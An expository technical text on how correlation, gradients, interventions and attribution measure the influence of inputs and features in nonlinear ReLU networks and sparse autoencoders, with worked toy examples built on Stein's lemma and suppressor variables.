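# Measuring how inputs and features influence one another in nonlinear neural networks

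## What counts as influence on a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Some of the intermediate numbers it computes track a recognisable property of the input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers call these numbers features. They want to know which inputs influence a feature and what the feature influences, because the answers can help explain why a network behaves as it does and how to change that behaviour.

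People use "influence" for at least four different quantities. In a nonlinear network, these can differ in size and sign, and one can be zero while another is large. For example, a feature may correlate strongly with an input that has no effect on it, or depend on an input it doesn't correlate with.

### Layers, activations and features

The units of a network sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the two steps as

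z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j, followed by x_j = f(z_j),

where w_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j and b_j is the bias. The result, x_j, is the unit's activation. The same word serves for the whole vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Computing every activation once, from input to output, is a forward pass, and whatever the network computes later than a given point lies downstream of it.

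A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 and ReLU(-0.6) = 0. Most of the difficulty in measuring influence comes from this nonlinearity. If f were linear, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and a single weight per input would determine how much any change in that input moves the output. Because ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, the same change can have its full effect in one sentence, part of its effect in another and none in a third, depending on which sums are above zero.

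A path between two units is a sequence of weights and nonlinear functions that leads from one to the other. If no path runs from a source to a target, we know without measuring anything that changing the source cannot alter the target. Even when a path exists, the source may have no effect on the target for a particular input, because a ReLU along the path outputs zero or because a second path cancels the first.

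The simplest candidate for a feature is the activation of a single unit. In trained networks this often works badly, since many units respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models each feature as having its own direction, and the layer's activation vector as the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap. Reading one feature along its direction then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it. This also makes influence harder to measure, because a change along one direction shifts the readings along the directions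 that overlap with it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train separately to split up such a mixture. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the usual equations. For a language model's activation vector h, an encoder computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of h as W_dec z + b_dec. The vector z is much longer than h, often with thousands of entries, and training pushes most of them to zero on any one input while keeping the reconstruction accurate. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction. The feature adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction.

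An SAE's directions and coefficients are candidates for features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also calls both of them candidates. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which doesn't guarantee that the original network uses each direction. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature with a good description in words may play no part in the network's computation. They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

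### Four questions under one name

The table lists the four questions people ask about influence. The source is the quantity whose influence is in question, and the target is the quantity it may influence.

| Question | Measure | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Do source and target vary together? | Correlation | How closely the two follow a straight line across a set of inputs, from -1 to 1 |
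| How fast does the target respond to a tiny change in the source? | Gradient | Change in the target per unit of change in the source |
| What happens to the target under a change of a stated size? | Intervention | The finite effect: the change in the target that actually follows |
| What share of this output is due to this input? | Attribution method | A portion of the difference between the output and its value at a baseline |

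An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that most of these measures can differ even in a linear model. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, a and b, as 1.05a + 10b. If someone puts $100,000 into a and $1,000 into b, the model predicts $115,000. The gradient is 1.05 for a and 10 for b, so another dollar is far better spent on b. But compared with investing nothing, a contributes $105,000 of the predicted capital and b only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local measure and the contribution a global one. Neither replaces the other, because an investor with another dollar to spend needs the local measure, while an accountant explaining the total needs the global one.

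The correlation between capital and a depends on which investors are in the group, so the formula alone does not determine it. Capital may rise with a across the group, or it may fall if the people who put most into a put little into b. The effect of a finite change does follow from the formula. For example, withdrawing all of b costs $10,000. Here, multiplying the gradient by the size of the change, which is the first-order estimate, gives the same figure. In a network with ReLUs, this estimate is only a linear prediction, and finding the actual effect requires setting the activation to its new value and running the rest of the network.

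Finite effects and shares also differ when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function x1·x2 at the point where both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a finite effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Shares have to add up to the total, and two standard attribution methods give each input a share of one half when the comparison is with both inputs at zero.

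Researchers have long known that these questions differ. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that for a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis explains what would make an image more or less of a car, but not the more basic question of what makes it a car. The difference still causes problems in current work on language models. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe how practitioners usually rank SAE features by how their activations vary with some behaviour across ordinary prompts, then intervene on the top-ranked features. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the layer's activations, ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or to a reference value such as its mean, and activation patching replaces it with its value from another prompt. This routine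 works only to the extent that a feature's association with the behaviour predicts the finite effect of intervening on it.

Sensitivity here means the rate at which an output responds to a very small change in a quantity, which is given by the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the same word for a rule that attribution methods should obey: if an input differs from the baseline in only one respect, and the prediction also differs, that difference must receive some of the credit. Other authors use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature fires on what it detects. "Influence functions", which estimate how individual training examples affect a trained model, are a different subject.

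### What to fix before measuring

An influence score is meaningful only once we specify what is influencing what, over which inputs, and compared with what. These choices make up the influence query. Sarpong and Commey credit an earlier framework, Quantitative Input Influence, with separating the query from the estimator that computes the answer. The query should be chosen first, because a better estimator cannot make up for a vague query.

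The source needs a definition and a scale. Scores for a pixel, a word and a whole sentence are not comparable, because these are different sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the scale of an SAE feature is partly a matter of convention, since doubling its decoder direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling also doubles the effect of raising the activation by one unit. Practitioners often remove the ambiguity by giving every decoder direction length 1, but a reader who compares gradients from two SAEs should check that both follow this convention.

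The target must be a single number, and the choice of number affects how large an influence appears. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word, then converts the logits into probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measuring in logits or log-probabilities where possible. Probability grows exponentially with the logit, so it exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. An intervention that changes a logit by the same amount in two prompts can therefore seem to have a large effect in one and almost none in the other.

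Measured influence also depends on the set of inputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) defines influence as the gradient averaged over a "distribution of interest". That distribution may be one image, all images of cats or a whole dataset, and each gives a different value for the influence of the same unit on the same output. For a single image, the average is the ordinary gradient at that image. Correlation also requires a set of inputs, because it is undefined for a single input.

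Describing the size of a change means specifying its direction and end point as well as its magnitude. Even removing a feature requires choosing a value to put in its place. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests claims about a visual model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, treats replacement by zero, by the mean over held-out data and by a counterfactual value as three distinct causal questions. In its experiments, attribution methods ranked the important connections highly with every replacement, but the effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention used to compute the scores. The replacement value therefore needs more careful choice when reporting the size of an effect than when only making a shortlist.

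An attribution depends on the baseline, just as the effect of an intervention depends on the replacement value. To choose a baseline, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they use an all-black image because black is the background. For DNA, where an all-zero input would be odd, they use the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice can change the result substantially. For the product x1·x2, a baseline of (0, 0) divides the credit equally between the inputs, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x2, because only x2 changed. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as correct, and they are right as long as the baseline is reported with the result.

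Influence on a feature means an effect inside the network, so measuring it does not show what causes what in the world that the data describe. The difference matters when inputs are correlated. A rise in one quantity may bring another up with it in the world, but an experimenter can raise one of the network's inputs and hold the other fixed, even if that combination rarely occurs in the data.

### Three small networks

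One can calculate exact numbers for networks with two inputs. Let x1 and x2 each follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8 between them. One can generate such pairs by drawing x1 and an independent standard normal number e, then setting x2 = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·e. The correlation is a property of the data, and none of the three networks contains a connection between x1 and x2.

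Feature T is a single threshold unit, T = ReLU(x1 - 1). One path leads to it from x1 and none from x2. T is zero until x1 passes 1, which happens for about 16 per cent of inputs, and then rises by the same amount as x1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a unit of the same form, with a bias of -10, to show how scores can jump at a threshold.

Feature V is the absolute value of x1, which a network can build from two ReLUs: V = |x1| = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(-x1). Two paths lead from x1 to V, one through a hidden unit with weight 1 that carries positive values of x1, and one through a hidden unit with weight -1 that carries negative values. As before, no path leads from x2 to V. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the same function in its experiments on how networks compute with overlapping features, because the function is simple to build and a network cannot produce it without the nonlinearity.

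Feature C is defined as C = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2), which equals min(1, x1 + x2). Both inputs connect to C through one shared hidden unit, which has weight -1 on each input and a bias of 1. C is 1 minus this unit's activation, so the two minus signs along each path cancel, and C rises with either input until x1 + x2 reaches 1. If x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.4, the hidden unit has activation 0.3 and C is 0.7. No ReLU follows the subtraction, so C is negative whenever x1 + x2 is negative.

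Here is one forward pass for each feature, all at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0.5.

| Feature | Sums before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Value of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.5 - 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V | 1.5 and -1.5 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| C | 1 - 1.5 - 0.5 = -1 | 0 | 1 - 0 = 1 |

At this input, C is at its maximum of 1, as it is for about 30 per cent of inputs. Researchers call this saturation. A small change in x1 or x2 leaves C at 1, because the inputs sum to 2 and C changes only if that sum falls by more than 1.

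## Measuring association: what correlation does and does not show

Correlation is the easiest of the four measures to compute, because it needs only recorded values of the source and the target over a set of inputs, without examining the network's inner workings or running it again. But the result depends on the inputs as much as on the network.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means:

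Cov(x, y) = E[(x - E[x])(y - E[y])],

where E[·] is the average over the set of inputs. Its size depends on the units of both quantities. Dividing it by the standard deviations of x and y gives the correlation, which has no units. Dividing it by the variance of x gives the regression slope of y on x, the steepness of the straight line that best predicts y from x. The slope is in units of y per unit of x, like a gradient, so it is the natural quantity to compare with one.

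If x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the threshold feature T = ReLU(x1 - 1) has a correlation of 0.607 with x1. This is well below 1, even though x1 alone determines T, because a straight line fits a function with a kink badly. Squaring the correlation gives 0.37, which statisticians call the share of variance explained. The remaining 63 per cent is variance that a straight line in x1 doesn't capture, not the effect of other inputs.

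The correlation of T with x2 is 0.485, even though x2 has no path to T. High values of x2 tend to come with high values of x1, which raise T. An input like x2 is confounded, meaning its association with the target comes from its association with something else that affects the target. Someone who saw only the recorded values of x2 and T could not tell this from a real but noisy effect.

### Stein's lemma

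For Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs, Stein's lemma gives an exact relation between covariances and gradients. The proof takes one integration by parts.

Suppose x is a single standard normal input with density p(x) = exp(-x²/2)/√(2π). Differentiating the density gives p'(x) = -x p(x). Therefore

E[x f(x)] = ∫ x f(x) p(x) dx = -∫ f(x) p'(x) dx = -[f(x) p(x)] + ∫ f'(x) p(x) dx = E[f'(x)].

The term in square brackets is the difference between f(x) p(x) at plus and minus infinity. It is zero because the density falls to zero faster than any ReLU network can grow. Because x has mean zero, E[x f(x)] is the covariance of x and f(x), so the covariance equals the average gradient.

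Several correlated inputs reduce to the same case. Write the input vector as x = m + Le, where m is the mean, e is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = S, the covariance matrix of the inputs. Applying the one-input result to each entry of e gives E[e f(x)] = Lᵀ E[grad f(x)], with Lᵀ coming from the chain rule. Multiplying both sides by L gives

Cov(x, f(x)) = S E[grad f(x)].

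In *Deterministic Variational Inference for Neural SDEs*, Peters and Kandemir (2020) use this identity to work out how a neural network's output covaries with a random input.

The gradient of T with respect to x1 is 1 on the 16 per cent of inputs where x1 exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.159. The gradient with respect to x2 is always 0. The lemma then gives Cov(x1, T) = 1 × 0.159 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.159 and Cov(x2, T) = 0.8 × 0.159 + 1 × 0 = 0.127. The second covariance arises entirely because x2 is correlated with x1, which affects T.

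Regression on all the inputs together undoes this mixing. Its slopes are S⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)), which by the lemma equals the average gradient. Regressing T on x2 alone gives a slope of 0.127, but regressing T on x1 and x2 together gives 0.159 for x1 and 0 for x2, the confounded input.

| Feature and input | Correlation | Slope on this input alone | Slope in joint regression | Gradient at single inputs |
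|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and x1 | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 or 1 |
| T and x2 | 0.485 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |
| V and x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 or 1 |
| V and x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a feature depends on two correlated inputs, the regression slope on one of them alone can exceed the feature's largest gradient. The gradient of C = min(1, x1 + x2) with respect to x1 is never more than 1, but regressing C on x1 alone gives a slope of 1.26, because the slope also includes the effect of the part of x2 that varies with x1.

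Joint regression needs enough data to separate the inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each estimated slope is about 2.8 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 50 times as large. If there are more inputs than examples, different sets of slopes fit the data equally well. This matters for features in a language model, where there may be thousands of candidates and many tend to be active together.

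The rows for V = |x1| show a different failure. As x1 increases, V falls by one unit per unit of x1 below zero and rises at the same rate above zero. These slopes cancel in the average gradient, so every entry based on averages is zero, and more data will not help. A scatter plot shows the V-shaped relationship, and correlating V with x1² instead of x1 also detects the dependence, giving a correlation of 0.94.

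The zero also depends on the mean of the inputs. If x1 has a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation, most inputs fall on the rising side of V. In the same network, the average gradient then becomes 0.68 and the correlation becomes 0.85.

### Choosing the inputs instead of recording them

Neuroscientists have long used this relation to study real neurons, under the name reverse correlation. They show an animal a randomly flickering pattern, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before each spike. If the flicker is Gaussian white noise, so that all its values are independent and equally variable, this average is proportional to the average gradient of the firing rate. The method requires no knowledge of the neuron's wiring. It has the same weakness seen with V, because some cells in the visual cortex respond equally to a light bar and a dark bar in the same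 place, which leaves their average pattern nearly blank. For these cells, experimenters compare the variance of the patterns before a spike with the variance of all the patterns, much as one correlates V with x1².

The experimenter chooses the flicker, so the inputs are Gaussian by design and x2 cannot be confounded with x1. We can do the same with a neural network around any input of interest. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes adding Gaussian noise δ with covariance Σ to an input x0, running the network, and averaging Σ⁻¹δ f(x0 + δ) over many draws. This estimates the average gradient near x0 using only forward passes, which helps when the gradient is unavailable or takes a lot of compute.

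Choosing the inputs can also greatly reduce the data needed. *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (Ioannidis and Montanari, 2017) recovers the weights of hidden units by estimating gradients at many points. If the method can query the function at chosen points, its guarantee requires a number of queries proportional to the number of input variables. With only a fixed sample of Gaussian inputs, the general guarantee requires a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of variables, because few samples lie near any given point.

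Torop and colleagues state the lemma for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. That condition is slightly too weak, since the function must also have no jumps. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when x1 exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Its average gradient is therefore 0, but its covariance with x1 is 0.242. ReLU networks are continuous, so they avoid this problem, but some sparse autoencoders use an activation that jumps from zero to a positive value.

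The 0.242 is the rate at which the unit's average output rises as the whole distribution of x1 shifts upwards. The step unit is also the gradient of T, so 0.242 measures how fast the average gradient of T changes under the same shift. Torop and colleagues use this to study interactions between inputs. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so their average is zero, but the covariance between the noise and the gradient gives the second derivatives of a smoothed version of the network.

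### Inputs that are not Gaussian

*Provable Tensor Methods for Learning Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models* (2014) calls the Gaussian assumption limiting, because real inputs are usually far from Gaussian. For example, when inputs are sparse, meaning zero most of the time, the slope and the average gradient can differ greatly.

Let x1 equal 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Then T is 1 when x1 is 2 and 0 when x1 is 0, so x1 and T are perfectly correlated, and the slope from regressing T on x1 is 0.5. The gradient is 1 at x1 = 2 and 0 at x1 = 0, so the average gradient is 0.1, a fifth of the slope.

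With a single input, the slope is always a weighted average of the gradient. The weights match the input's distribution if it is Gaussian, but not in general. For this sparse input, the slope weights every point between 0 and 2 equally, including values that never occur. T has a gradient of 1 over half that range, so the slope is 0.5. It correctly predicts the change in T when x1 goes from 0 to 2, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The average gradient describes the effect of very small changes in x1, nine in ten of which happen at x1 = 0 and have no effect on T.

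When the inputs are not Gaussian, joint regression can also give a nonzero slope to an input that has no effect. Suppose x1 is again standard normal, but x2 = x1². The two inputs are uncorrelated, and T still depends only on x1. Regressing T on both gives slopes of 0.159 for x1 and 0.121 for x2. The slope for x2 is nonzero because x2 helps fit the curvature in T, which a linear term in x1 cannot fit. A nonzero slope in a joint regression is therefore weak evidence that the input has an effect, unless there is reason to think the inputs are close to Gaussian.

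Inside a network, the Gaussian condition fails at the first ReLU even if the original inputs satisfied it. Let u = ReLU(x1), and build the same feature as T = ReLU(u - 1). The extra ReLU doesn't change T, because it zeroes only values that the second ReLU would zero anyway. But half the values of u are zero. Regressing T on u gives a slope of 0.368, while the average gradient of T with respect to u is still 0.159. SAE feature activations have a similar distribution, usually with far more zeros.

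A more general form of the lemma drops the Gaussian condition and asks for the density of the inputs in its place. Define the score function as score(x) = -grad ln p(x), which points in the direction in which the density falls fastest. Then

E[f(x) score(x)] = E[grad f(x)].

The proof again uses integration by parts, as *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (2014) notes, because p(x) score(x) equals -grad p(x). For a Gaussian, the score is S⁻¹(x - m), and the identity reduces to the ordinary lemma. Some papers, including *Score-Based Modeling of Effective Langevin Dynamics* (2025), define the score without the minus sign, so the minus sign appears in the identity instead.

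*Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) gives the conditions for the identity: the density must be differentiable, both averages must exist, and f(x) p(x) must go to zero as x goes to infinity. The identity fails for an input that stops at a hard edge. For example, if x is always positive with density exp(-x), its score is 1 everywhere, so the identity would make the average gradient equal to the average output. Adding a constant to f would then change the result, even though it doesn't change the gradient of f. The identity leaves out the value of f(x) p(x) at the edge, x = 0. The activation u also has an edge at zero, and half its values are exactly zero, so it has no density there to differentiate, while the two-valued sparse input has no density anywhere.

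Even for smooth inputs, recovering the average gradient from associations requires knowing the score. In *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*, Gao, Makkuva and colleagues (2018) report that standard density estimators do not converge to the right score, and they construct an estimator that does. When it fits a quadratic to the log-density around each point, their error bound falls as n^(-2/(d + 6)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of inputs. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many samples for two inputs and about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as many for a hundred. The bound is for smooth densities in general, and a density of known form would be easier, but the layers of a language model have thousands of dimensions. If the network is available, computing its gradients and averaging them is far simpler than recovering the average from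 associations.

### Multiplying along layers

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of gradients of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the exact gradient through all of them at any given input. But multiplying the correlation between an input and a hidden unit by the correlation between that unit and the output does not generally give the correlation between the input and the output.

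When T is built in two steps, x1 has a correlation of 0.856 with u, and u has a correlation of 0.821 with T. The product of these is 0.70, but the correlation of x1 with T is 0.607. With two paths, adding the products can give a total above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For example, a network can pass x1 through unchanged by computing ReLU(x1) - ReLU(-x1). Each hidden unit has a correlation of 0.856 in absolute value with both the input and the output, so each path contributes 0.73, and the two add up to 1.47. The hidden units are correlated with each other, so adding their contributions counts shared variation twice. Multiplying the Jacobians along each path and adding the results gives the correct answer of 1, because only one path is active for any given input.

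The product of the correlations along a path sometimes equals the correlation between its endpoints. For example, the correlation between x2 and x1 is 0.8 and the correlation between x1 and T is 0.607. Their product is 0.485, which is the correlation between x2 and T. But the link between x2 and x1 exists only in the data, so the network doesn't contain the path from x2 through x1 to T.

Averaging the Jacobians before multiplying them causes a related error. The average gradient of u with respect to x1 is 0.5, and that of T with respect to u is 0.159. Their product is 0.079, half the true average gradient of T with respect to x1, which is 0.159. The product is too small because the first ReLU is on whenever the second is, so the two gradients are not independent.

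Look and colleagues multiply average Jacobians to make their calculation tractable, which they say requires that activations in different layers share very little information. In their test on a network with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, the shared information was already negligible with 16 units per layer and shrank further as the layers got wider. This gives some support for multiplying averages in wide layers with many weak connections, but not for a feature such as T, which depends on a single chain of units. Features that researchers single out for study may be closer to T than to a typical unit.

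### Inputs that only cancel noise

Correlation is more useful than the gradient for some purposes, such as finding which inputs carry information about a feature, though the discussion so far has favored the gradient. A network can depend strongly on an input that carries no information about the feature it computes, and the gradient alone would then be misleading about where that information is.

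Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x1 = s + d. The second picks up only the disturbance, so x2 = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, since x1 - x2 = s. The weights, 1 and -1, are equal in size, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal.

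Suppose a model outputs x1 − x2, where x1 = s + d is a signal plus noise and x2 = d is the noise alone. If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, the output has a correlation of 0.71 with x1 and 0 with x2. The gradient, however, is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Intervening to raise x2 by one unit while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by one unit, as the gradient predicts. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress the noise in x1.

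A suppressor is associated with the target only when another input is held constant. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, as x1 is caused by s and d. Over all inputs, s and d are unrelated, but among inputs with the same value of x1, a larger d requires a smaller s, so x2 becomes perfectly informative about the signal.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor gets the larger weight. Two classes have means of 1.5 and -1.5 on the first channel and identical means on the second, and the noise on the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The output of the best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

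Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse. The filter is the set of weights that extracts a quantity from the data. The pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, that quantity appears in each input. For a linear model with one output and filter w, they prove that the matching pattern is

a = S w / Var(output),

which is the covariance of each input with the output, up to a common scale. In the subtraction example, S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the filter (1, -1) gives the pattern (1, 0). The suppressor gets zero. Filter and pattern point the same way if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, a condition that brain recordings hardly ever meet.

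The formula for the pattern is Stein's lemma applied to a linear function, whose gradient is w everywhere. For a nonlinear network with Gaussian inputs, the average gradient replaces the filter, and the pattern is still the covariance between the inputs and the output. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a surgeon needs the pattern to find where in the brain a function originates, while an engineer building a brain-computer interface needs the filter to decode a signal accurately.

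The pattern would mislead someone who wanted to change the output. For T with the original inputs, it is proportional to (0.159, 0.127), so x2 gets nearly as much credit as x1 even though x2 has no effect on the output. Covariance thus credits a confounded input with influence it does not have, although it correctly gives a suppressor a score of zero for information.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show how much a filter depends on the noise. They take the same subtraction problem and rotate the direction of the disturbance while keeping the signal fixed. The weights must rotate too, to stay perpendicular to the disturbance. For instance, if the disturbance enters the two inputs with opposite signs, the best weights change from (1, -1) to (1, 1). The second weight changes sign even though the second input still contains no signal. A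 brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, uses the (1, 1) case to explain why it reports covariances between brain connections and predicted scores instead of the model's weights.

Kindermans and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks with PatternNet. For each neuron, they learn from data a direction along which the input varies with the output. In the simplest version, this is the covariance of the input with the output, divided by the variance of the output. To judge a direction, they subtract the signal it implies from the input and check how well a linear fit to the remainder predicts the neuron's output. In VGG16, an image classifier, the learned directions left less information about the output in the remainder than the neurons' own weight vectors did. They take this as evidence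 that much of the neurons' weight serves to cancel disturbances. But the test measures where the input carries information about the output, so a linear neuron's weight vector can score badly and still describe exactly how the neuron responds to any change in its input.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) constructs a nonlinear problem with a suppressor, using two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 - d and x3 = d, and the task is to tell whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier takes the sign of (x1 - x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. The gradient of this product with respect to x3 is s1 - s2, which is almost never zero, even though x3 alone doesn't help with the task. In the paper's simulation, the gradient and two popular methods that fit a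 linear model around each input (LIME and KernelSHAP) all gave x3 substantial importance.

The proposed remedy, PatternLocal, converts the linear model fitted around an input into a pattern, using covariances weighted towards nearby data. In the example, it gives x3 an importance of almost zero. The proof that this importance is exactly zero uses the covariances of the full data set, so it applies when the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow, round neighbourhood, the data have about the same spread in every direction, so the pattern is again proportional to the gradient and x3 is again rated as important. What the method measures therefore depends partly on the width of the neighbourhood.

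Gjølbye and colleagues also test PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images in which simple shapes determine the class. In some versions the background noise is smoothed, so pixels outside the shapes can help a network remove noise from the pixels inside them. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, two edge detectors matched or beat it. An edge detector uses only the image, not the network. It can still score well because the benchmark counts the shapes' pixels as the right answer, whether or not the network uses others. The benchmark therefore treats credit for a background pixel as a false positive, even if the network uses that pixel to remove noise and the credit correctly reports its influence.

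Another approach changes the inputs before training. Whitening replaces them with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether this reduces the credit that suppressors receive. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's lemma implies that the covariance and the average gradient are equal in the whitened coordinates. However, each new coordinate may combine several original inputs, so its score may not correspond to a single pixel or sensor.

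The same distinction applies inside a language model. A linear probe is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from a layer's activations, and its weights are a filter. They may include directions that help only by cancelling other activity in the layer, so adding the weight vector to the activations need not produce the property that the probe detects. Ranking SAE features by their correlation with a behaviour can put a feature like x2 near the top because it occurs alongside the one the network uses, and will miss a feature that the network uses only to cancel noise.

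## Measuring the response to a small change with gradients

A gradient describes what happens when one source changes slightly and the other numbers in the same layer stay fixed, which a correlation does not. Computing a gradient requires access to the network, not just a record of its activations.

The Jacobian J collects these gradients for a whole layer, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A small change δ to the inputs, called a perturbation, changes the outputs by about Jδ.

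### How a perturbation passes through layers

A layer of ReLU units acts on a perturbation in two steps. It multiplies the perturbation by its weight matrix W, and the biases drop out because they don't change. The ReLUs then pass on the change in every unit whose sum is positive and block the change in the others. Blocking amounts to multiplying by a mask D, a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each unit that is off. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of L layers is

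J = D_L W_L ... D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.

The weights are the same for every input, but the masks depend on which units the input switches on. Consider a network with two hidden units and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), y1 = ReLU(h1 - h2), y2 = ReLU(h1 + 2·h2).

The table follows a rise of 0.1 in x1 through this network at two inputs.

| Step | At x1 = 1, x2 = 2 | At x1 = 1, x2 = -2 |
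|---|---|---|
| Hidden sums | 3 and -1 | -1 and 3 |
| Hidden units that are on | h1 | h2 |
| Output sums | 3 and 3 | -3 and 6 |
| Outputs that are on | y1 and y2 | y2 |
| Change in the hidden sums | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Change in h1 and h2 | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 |
| Change in the output sums | 0.1 and 0.1 | -0.1 and 0.2 |
| Change in y1 and y2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Rows of the Jacobian | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) and (2, -2) |

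The same perturbation changes both outputs at one input and only y2 at the other. The gradient of y2 with respect to x2 changes sign, from 1 to -2, although the weights are the same.

The gradient predicts the change exactly until some unit switches on or off. If x1 starts at 1 and x2 stays at 2, h2 switches on once x1 passes 2. When x1 reaches 3, the gradient from the starting point predicts outputs of 5 and 5, but the network gives 4 and 7.

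Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, call the on or off states of all the units an activation pattern. They prove that these patterns divide the input space into convex regions, with a different linear function in each. For a network with m inputs and n layers of k units each, the number of patterns grows at most in proportion to k^(mn). The gradient at an input gives the network's exact response to any change that stays within that input's region, but no information about neighbouring regions.

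One backward pass through a network gives the gradient of a single target with respect to every source, so screening thousands of candidate sources for one target takes little compute. A forward-mode pass gives the response of every output to a single perturbation. Computing the full Jacobian, the matrix of every output's gradient with respect to every input, takes many such passes, and the result can be too large to store. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) studies attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. The Jacobian of attention takes memory proportional to the square of the text length times the square of the layer's width, so the researchers avoid building it. They start from a random perturbation and alternate forward-mode and backward passes 50 times, which converges on the direction that the attention block stretches most.

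### Signed, unsigned and scaled gradients

For a single input, the signed gradient gives the strength and direction of the response. Three averages summarise it over many inputs. The average signed gradient is the rate at which the average output changes if x1 rises slightly on every input. The mean absolute gradient leaves out the direction of each response. The root mean square also leaves it out, and gives extra weight to large gradients.

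| Feature and input | Average signed gradient | Mean absolute gradient | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and x1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| T and x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V and x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
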